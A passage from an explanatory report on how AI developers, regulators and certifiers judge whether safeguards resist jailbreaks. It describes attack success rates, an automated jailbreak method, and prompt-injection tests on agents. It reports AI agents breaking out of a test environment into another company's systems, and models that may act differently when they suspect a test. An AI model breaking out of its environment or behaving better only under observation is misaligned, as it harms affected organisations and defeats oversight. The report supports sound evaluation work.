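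The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours. This is reasonable for a novice working alone, but less certain for one with automated tools. FAR.AI's lower limit on the cost of its automated search, $14,200, is less than half the budget of the novice in the example, so such a person might be able to pay for a successful search.

### How far expert guesses drive the result

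The testers' hours are the best-measured input to the model. The example lists expert assessment as the evidence for several other steps, including whether the requests are representative and whether the uplift model is conservative. Few people have attempted this kind of attack, so experts have little data on how many would try or how long they would persist.

In the illustrative example, the company passes by $5 million. If experts had expected 12 attempts a year instead of ten, the uplift would have been $54 million and the company would have failed. If the guesses for the number of attempts and the damage could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the uplift could be from $5 million to $405 million. That is an 81-fold range, whereas the safeguards reduced the uplift only about sixfold.

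The safeguards remove 83% of the uplift whatever the guesses for the number of attempts and the damage, because both numbers multiply the uplift with and without safeguards equally. The calculation is therefore better for comparing two sets of safeguards than for estimating total harm. A company could set T at the estimated uplift of an earlier, weaker AI model that it had released without these safeguards. If it used the same two guesses for both AI models, they would cancel out, but it would have to justify the claim that the earlier one was safe enough.

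Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and advise caution when a safety case depends heavily on the model's details. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Developers can choose pessimistic inputs, but Clymer and colleagues point out that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

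Dividing a risk estimate into parts lets people find out where they disagree, though the result isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than experts' direct guesses of the total risk. Officials and Anthropic had no estimate divided this way in their dispute over Claude Fable 5.

### Whether fixes outpace new jailbreaks

Daily updates help only if each one blocks more than the exact technique that prompted it. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest a separate test for cases where jailbreaks are rare. When a tester finds one, the company makes several variations, gives them to different testers, and measures how long each keeps working as the updates continue. This provides more data than waiting for testers to find several jailbreaks independently.

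Fixes have had mixed results in practice. Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique almost every time, but the AI Security Institute found new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, even though OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones.

The last resort in the example is to restrict access. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within about five hours of receiving the government's letter, which showed that a company can do this quickly. But it acted under an order and disagreed that the jailbreak was serious. A safety case that relies on voluntary withdrawal also has to persuade the reader that the company would accept the loss of revenue.

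### Whether jailbroken models lose ability

An elaborate jailbreak can make a model worse at the task, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. If this loss were large and reliable, a safety case could count it as extra protection. Sharma and colleagues used similar reasoning to estimate that Constitutional Classifiers lowered the chance of finishing a 50-step project from 8% to about two in a million, because attackers would often get only half-detailed answers.

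Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and gave the models five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real products. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would.

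Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. At that rate, a model that usually answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would answer about 40. Opus 4.6, with the most time to reason, lost only 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every set of questions than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore do better with a jailbroken leading model than with a weaker one that answers freely.

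The strongest attack, the AI Security Institute's automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced performance even less, lowering Opus 4.6's score by 2%. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest classifier, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues checked whether the versions that were best at evading the classifier did more damage to the answers, and found no such pattern.

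Other attacks still involved a trade-off. Some complicated codes got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Most of the 28 jailbreaks didn't defeat the current classifiers. If a developer found a way to stop the automated method, attackers might therefore have to return to techniques that make the model less useful.

The losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. This may not hold for agents in general, since the jailbreaks that AISI found for GPT-5.6 apparently did not lower its scores on hacking benchmarks.

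Zhu and colleagues studied only one company's models and substituted harmless questions for dangerous ones, though they expect the trend to hold elsewhere. They recommend that safety cases for leading models not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of ability, and that developers measure the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Clymer and colleagues had already made the cautious assumption in their simulation that an assistant whose safeguards have failed is as capable as one that never had any.

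Even a small loss could matter over a long project. In the 50-step illustration, lowering the chance of success at each step by 2% would reduce the chance of finishing from about 8% to about 3%. That reduction is useful protection if attackers can't retry a failed step, but 3% is still far above two in a million.

### Safeguards that are missing or bypassed

The uplift model assumes that the safeguards are running. In the example, the company supports this by promising to follow its own policies and by arguing that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But a company can also leave its own safeguards off. Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for its contractors' conversations for 11 months. Stein-Perlman had written a year earlier that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate if switched on, but that it was unclear whether they were always on.

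He considered theft a larger problem. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without classifiers or bans, just like a user of an open-weight model. Anthropic claimed to be well protected against organised criminals, but its security standard excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the parameters. Stein-Perlman objected that many attackers can hack an insider. Companies have since added protections, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra mentions stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model). A complete safety case must estimate the chance of theft and add the resulting harm to the total.

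The model also has to behave in tests as it does with real users. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that deliberate deception was implausible here, partly because models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Astra has since shown that a model can often suspect it is in a simulation. If a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, the hours testers spend getting past its safeguards will overstate its resistance, even if it isn't trying to help attackers.

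### GovAI's proposed standard for biological misuse

Two companies could follow the same method and still produce safety cases that nobody can compare, because they chose different requests, testers and thresholds. The research organisation GovAI published proposals to deal with this in 2026, in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The report makes seven recommendations, grouped under four principles:

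- **Comparable results.** Companies should report how their safeguards perform on shared tests, for each category of biological risk, along with false positive rates. They should also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.
- **The actual product.** They should assess the safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.
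- **Changing requirements.** They should specify how the safeguards will become stronger as a model's biological uplift grows, even within one official capability level, and how they will respond to new findings.
- **Legitimate science.** They should give vetted researchers access to more capable versions, and add other forms of oversight if they relax the restrictions for these users.

Reporting results for each version of a product would be especially useful, because a single result for "the model" would be wrong for some users. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters but different safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra completes far more cyber tasks for verified defenders than for ordinary users. Separate reporting would also have required Anthropic to consider the version its contractors used, though a company that didn't know its filters were off might still have reported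 them as on.

GovAI's proposals are not yet a full method for deciding whether safeguards are adequate. The report notes that current evaluations mostly focus on the model and don't cover every layer of protection, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines how evaluators could combine results for all the layers into "safeguard levels", showing whether a product is adequately protected against particular kinds of attacker. A level would be easier to use than an estimate in dollars or deaths and require fewer guesses about how many attackers there are. But someone would still have to decide which level a given capability requires, and that decision depends on the same guesses.

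### What companies have published

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given a reasonable outline of their safeguards against biological misuse and decent evidence that these were robust, but that the evidence was "not a full valid safety case". Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI hadn't explained what its "filters" did.

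Companies mostly publish evidence for the first half of the argument in Clymer and colleagues' example. They report jailbreak attempts, hours of testing and refusal rates. They rarely publish how many attackers they expect, how much harm a successful attack would cause or how much risk they would accept, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

OpenAI has since moved towards formal safety cases. In September 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would meet the standard of a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The accompanying guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. They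 concern the dangers of training, so they don't explain how to estimate the harm users could do with a jailbreak.

In November, OpenAI published a broader account of how it manages risk from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages: research in isolated systems, use by staff, and release to customers. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

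After release, OpenAI also searches for misuse by combining information from several accounts. This could catch attackers who spread a project over many accounts to avoid a ban, a possibility the company's earlier argument about bans left open. To include this protection in a safety case, OpenAI would have to measure how often the search catches these attackers and how long it takes.

OpenAI has published its procedure, its early guidelines for training, and test results for particular models, but it doesn't appear to have published a complete safety case for any model. Its public documents on GPT-6 Astra contain no calculation of expected harm based on attackers' effort, and the Safeguards Report supporting the model's release is internal. OpenAI could publish the threshold and the structure of the argument without revealing how to get past a classifier.

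Independent reviewers could also check the confidential parts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The four organisations will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers. To check a safety case for misuse, the reviewers would need the testers' raw results, the experts' estimates and permission to rerun the calculation with less favourable numbers.

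## Legal tests and certificates in China, the EU and the United States

OpenAI chose the four organisations that will review its models, and it set the terms of their access. A government or certification body can instead decide in advance what a developer must show, to whom and by when. China has the most precise test, with pass marks in percentages. EU law imposes a broad duty to resist attacks, but the EU has been slow to define that duty. In the United States, federal testing is voluntary, and one state will require outside audits.

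### China's question banks

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must first file it with the authorities and submit a safety assessment. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, explains how to carry out the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, this document supports Article 17 of China's rules on generative AI. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025 as national standard GB/T 45654-2025. Both versions use three banks of questions and the same pass marks.

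| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test whether answers are safe | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first bank covers 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and copyright infringement. The 2024 document also tells companies to watch for AI that could write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but neither appears by name among the 31 risks.

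A strength of the Chinese test is that its third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and religions, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss every sensitive subject.

The company writes the questions itself and should update them at least once a month. Under the 2024 rules, it can also carry out the assessment or hire someone else to do it. If the company does the assessment, at least three responsible people must sign the report, including its legal representative.

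A score of 95% on 300 questions allows 15 wrong answers. Chance matters a little, since a model that refuses only 93% of all such questions would still pass about one time in ten. The larger problem is that an attacker doesn't choose questions at random. If a model answers 5% of forbidden questions, someone who tries 20 will get one answered on average, and can then ask more questions of the same kind.

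The standard also doesn't require companies to disguise the questions as an attacker would. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro could therefore pass. In FAR.AI's test, it refused every direct request, but nearly every jailbreak worked. DeepSeek and other companies helped draft the 2025 standard.

A conscientious company might include jailbreaks in its question banks. But the standard also suggests using a question bank to improve the model and then testing it again, which makes a good score less informative unless the company keeps some questions out of training.

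The English translators of TC260's document explain that the Chinese word in its title can mean either "safety" or "security". They chose "safety" because the document mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. That focus helps explain the test, which gives a reasonable idea of what ordinary users will see. A model that fails it has little chance of resisting an attacker.

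Under the 2025 standard, companies are to monitor inputs continuously for injection and adversarial attacks, but assessors check this by reading documents and logs, without attacking the system themselves.

Another rule may do more to stop a persistent attacker. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version lets each company set the number. Both versions limit how often someone can try, but only if the company's filters recognise the attempts.

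In its *Translation Snapshot* (2025), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards while they rush to develop new models.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. High-risk systems include software for hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Where appropriate, their safeguards must deal with poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information. The Act has no question bank or pass mark.

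A program that scores CVs is high-risk, so its provider would have to consider that a candidate might hide an instruction to approve the application. The article applies less clearly to a jailbreak, because the person typing is usually an authorised user. In any case, an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses.

For most of those uses, providers assess their own systems. They describe the cybersecurity measures in technical documentation, which they must keep for the authorities. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as many products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside assessment under other EU laws.

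Technical standards are supposed to explain what "resilient" means. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the draft on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was still unfinished that November. Until the Commission lists a standard, each provider must decide for itself how much resistance is enough and be ready to defend its decision.

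Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed delaying it through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package moves the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", its provider must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

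A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. It calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and lists jailbreaks and retraining as examples of such pressure. The company has to examine whether attackers could get around the safeguards and whether the safeguards might become less effective over time. Its testers should be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers the company expects. In most cases, the company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators.

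The company sends its findings to the Commission's AI Office in a report on the model, normally by the time of release. This comes much closer than Article 15 to requiring a demonstration of resistance. But the company decides what level of risk is acceptable and has to justify its choice, so one company could consider a model "sufficiently robust" if experts need seven hours to jailbreak it, while another could require seven weeks.

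No published defence against retraining has held up well in independent tests. A company that wants to release a powerful open-weight model under the code would therefore do better to show that even a retrained version lacks the dangerous ability, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duties and show in some other way that it does.

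Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or the source code. It can require a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The power to evaluate models matters most for resistance to misuse, because the Commission could hire people to attack the safeguards instead of relying on the company's report. But the Commission isn't required to do this before a release, and a company doesn't need its approval to put a model on the market.

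### The American order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's executive order on AI security created a process for federal testing before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that testing may build on CAISI's existing work under voluntary agreements.

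The order doesn't require proof that a model resists manipulation. Burg and Worcester (2026), in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, report that the evaluation assesses a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide whether the order covers it. This evaluation can identify models that need strong safeguards, but it doesn't measure whether those safeguards work.

If a developer provided the safeguards, officials could still use the 30 days to attack them. That would be enough time for a serious attempt, since the AI Security Institute found its first jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 within a few hours.

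The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Mondaq expects participation to be nearly compulsory in practice, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. The government showed how much pressure it could apply when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 ten days after the order. But Anthropic had worked with the government before the model's release, so taking part doesn't rule out later action.

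### Illinois's audits from 2028

An Illinois law goes further and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The first audits are due from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

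The developer pays the auditor, but according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, payment can't depend on the result and the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors need technical expertise in AI safety. The developer must let auditors see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

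Within 30 days, the public gets a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for each later one.

The auditor must determine whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Illinois law, in the words of Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but does not have to try any jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirming that a developer's own assessment was sound from testing its claims by independent methods. Illinois requires something close to the first. If a developer's framework promises 500 hours of red teaming, an auditor can check that the testers worked 500 hours, but a developer that promised only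 50 would pass more easily.

An audit of this kind can still find serious failures. An auditor who compared Anthropic's promises with its settings and logs might have noticed that its bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors. Jailbreak tests on a properly configured system would not reveal this.

### AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents

Companies that buy AI agents need evidence before 2028, and some want it for a particular product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, sells certification combined with insurance. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes AIUC's plan to test agents against its standard, AIUC-1, and offer better insurance terms for safer agents, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. The policies could, for example, cover the damage if a sales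 agent exposed customers' personal data.

AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and harm to society. One requires qualified third parties to test an agent's resistance to adversarial inputs and prompt injection, according to the testing company LatticeFlow AI. Others cover harmful outputs and unauthorised use of tools.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), written by the first authorised auditor, explains the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks:

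1. AIUC examines the agent and the company's documents and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC helps the company fill the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic threats, such as prompt injection and attempts to make it misuse tools or leak data.
4. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of a payment agent that might issue a refund it has no authority to make. The company that set up the agent would show that it limits which tools the agent can use and how much money the agent can move. A tester would then try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions or open restricted data. This tests the whole product, including its permissions. AIUC points out that testing the underlying model alone can't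 establish whether a company has set up its agent safely.

Sensiba, another auditor, says that an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. If 3,000 random prompts all failed, the success rate of such prompts would be at most about 0.1%, by the rule of three. That would be a good result for an agent that had never faced attackers, but an attacker with an automated tool could send thousands of prompts a day and adapt them along the way. Neither Schellman nor the consultancy CompliancePoint, in its guide to the standard, mentions a maximum allowed attack success rate, so a buyer should ask for the actual results.

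The evidence is weakest for the most serious misuse. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on such misuse and on harmful outputs. He advises buyers to look at the specific tests behind these requirements.

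### Who pays the examiner

A company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its own auditor and decides which agent to submit. Auditors compete for repeat business, so a strict auditor may lose customers. AIUC has a larger conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, helps companies prepare, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

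AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on the insurance if they certified unsafe agents. This is a better safeguard than rating agencies had, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than its insurance partners. It also works only for harm that leads to a claim, so an insurer has a clear reason to care about unauthorised refunds but less reason to care about an agent that helps a user attack someone who never finds out how it happened.

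Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice, which keeps the final review separate from the preparation. The attack tests are still not independent, because AIUC runs them after helping to fix the product.

### Common Criteria: testing against a stated threat

Governments faced similar questions decades ago about ordinary security products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Their main answer is Common Criteria, an international standard from the 1990s. The developer, or a group of buyers, writes down what the product protects, which threats it must resist and the conditions under which it is assumed to operate. A licensed laboratory then examines the design and tries to break the product. The developer pays the laboratory, but a separate certification body, often a government agency, supervises the work and issues the certificate.

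The laboratory scores each attack by the effort it takes, adding up points for the time needed and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. A product resists attackers of "basic" potential only if every workable attack the laboratory finds scores at least 10. Higher levels require 14, 20 or 25.

No laboratory has to score chatbots this way, but the method is useful for comparison. Suppose one expert can find a universal jailbreak in seven hours with public information, unlimited attempts and an ordinary computer. In the standard's general table, expertise scores 6 points and the other factors score 0, so the chatbot would fail even the lowest level. If the expert also needed sensitive inside information about the safeguards, that would add 7 points. The total of 13 would be enough for the lowest level but not the next.

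By this measure, the best-protected chatbots of 2025 were easy to break. The comparison is harsh, because a smart card does one narrow job while a chatbot has to answer questions on almost any subject. Still, AIUC-1 could borrow the idea of stating the skill, time and knowledge of the attackers a product has withstood. Buyers would find that more useful than a mention of thousands of prompts.

Stating which threats a certificate covers doesn't help if nobody reads the statement. Microsoft obtained a fairly high Common Criteria rating for Windows 2000 in 2002, but against requirements that assumed cooperative, well-managed users and only casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but a company that connected Windows 2000 to the internet faced different attackers.

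Under the EU's AI Act, a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme can count as evidence that a high-risk AI system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate covers those requirements. The first such scheme, EUCC, is based on Common Criteria.

### MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark

Auditors could also use a common set of attacks, so that results from different products are comparable. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, released a draft of one. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* explains that testers first measure how safely a model answers hazardous prompts, then repeat the test with jailbreaks such as role-play, misdirection and codes. The same automated grader judges both sets of answers, and the fall in the score between the two tests is called the "resilience gap".

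Of 39 text models, 35 received a lower safety grade under attack, and the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points. For five models that also accept images, the average score fell by 25.27 points. These results are good evidence that a score on undisguised questions, like the one in China's test, overstates how safe a model is under attack.

A buyer who looks only at the gap can be misled. A model that falls from 95% to 80% has a gap of 15 points, while one that falls from 60% to 50% has a gap of 10, although it gives far more unsafe answers. Like FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, the benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. MLCommons sensibly presents the benchmark as a source of records for auditors who check a company's risk management. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026 with more attacks and a more accurate grader.

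### Whether a certificate can stay valid

AIUC's chief executive compares its work with car crash tests. But an AI agent's model, instructions and tools may all change within a year of the test, and attackers learn new methods, while a car and the walls it might hit stay the same.

Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly this happens. Anthropic released it in June 2026 and added a new classifier in July. By November, Anthropic had replaced it with Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2. Franco found Fable 5.1 much easier to persuade than Fable 5, so a buyer in November would have learned very little about the product on sale from an annual certificate issued in June.

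Existing schemes deal with change mainly through expiry dates and repeated tests.

| Scheme | How long a result lasts | What leads to a new test |
|---|---|---|
| China's question banks | No expiry date in the standard | An important model update |
| Outside certificates for high-risk AI in the EU | Up to four years for listed uses, five for regulated products | A substantial modification |
| Illinois audit | One year | The calendar |
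| AIUC-1 | 12 months | The calendar, at least every three months |
| Common Criteria under EUCC | Normally up to five years | A significant change or new vulnerability |

AIUC-1's quarterly tests are relatively frequent. HITRUST, which certifies information security, has drafted a requirement for red teaming or similar tests at least once a year. But if someone publishes a working attack the day after a quarterly test, the AIUC-1 certificate could be misleading for almost three months. Zeltser also notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and recommends asking for evidence from the latest retest. Buyers may overlook this limitation as certificates become more visible. Since June 2026, companies have been able to display an AIUC-1 mark on their entries in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance.

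It makes more sense to test AI systems after they change than to test them only on fixed dates. AIUC's advice to financial regulators lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, such as a different model version, a new tool, wider permissions or a higher spending limit. Often only part of the assessment needs repeating. If a company gives its email agent access to a bank account, testers should try attacks on the payments but may not need to repeat every test of its email summaries.

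This depends on the company knowing that something has changed. Many agents run on another company's model, and that company may add a new classifier or change the model's training without any action by the agent's developer. AIUC recommends contracts that require suppliers to announce changes. Its list also includes changes in the threat environment, which matter because a new jailbreak can make an unchanged product unsafe.

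Duties after release provide some oversight between tests. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and report serious incidents. Under the code of practice, companies keep monitoring their models and update their reports to the AI Office. From January 2027, Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. These duties mostly reveal attacks that somebody notices, so a jailbreak that a small group keeps secret could go undetected.

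EUCC ties such duties to the certificate. The holder has to watch for new vulnerabilities and analyse their effects, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. A certificate for an AI agent could work the same way. It would name the exact configuration and the attackers it covers, and lapse if the company failed to fix a serious jailbreak within, say, two weeks. Searching for jailbreaks throughout the year would cost more than an annual audit, but it would give buyers a much better reason to rely on the certificate.
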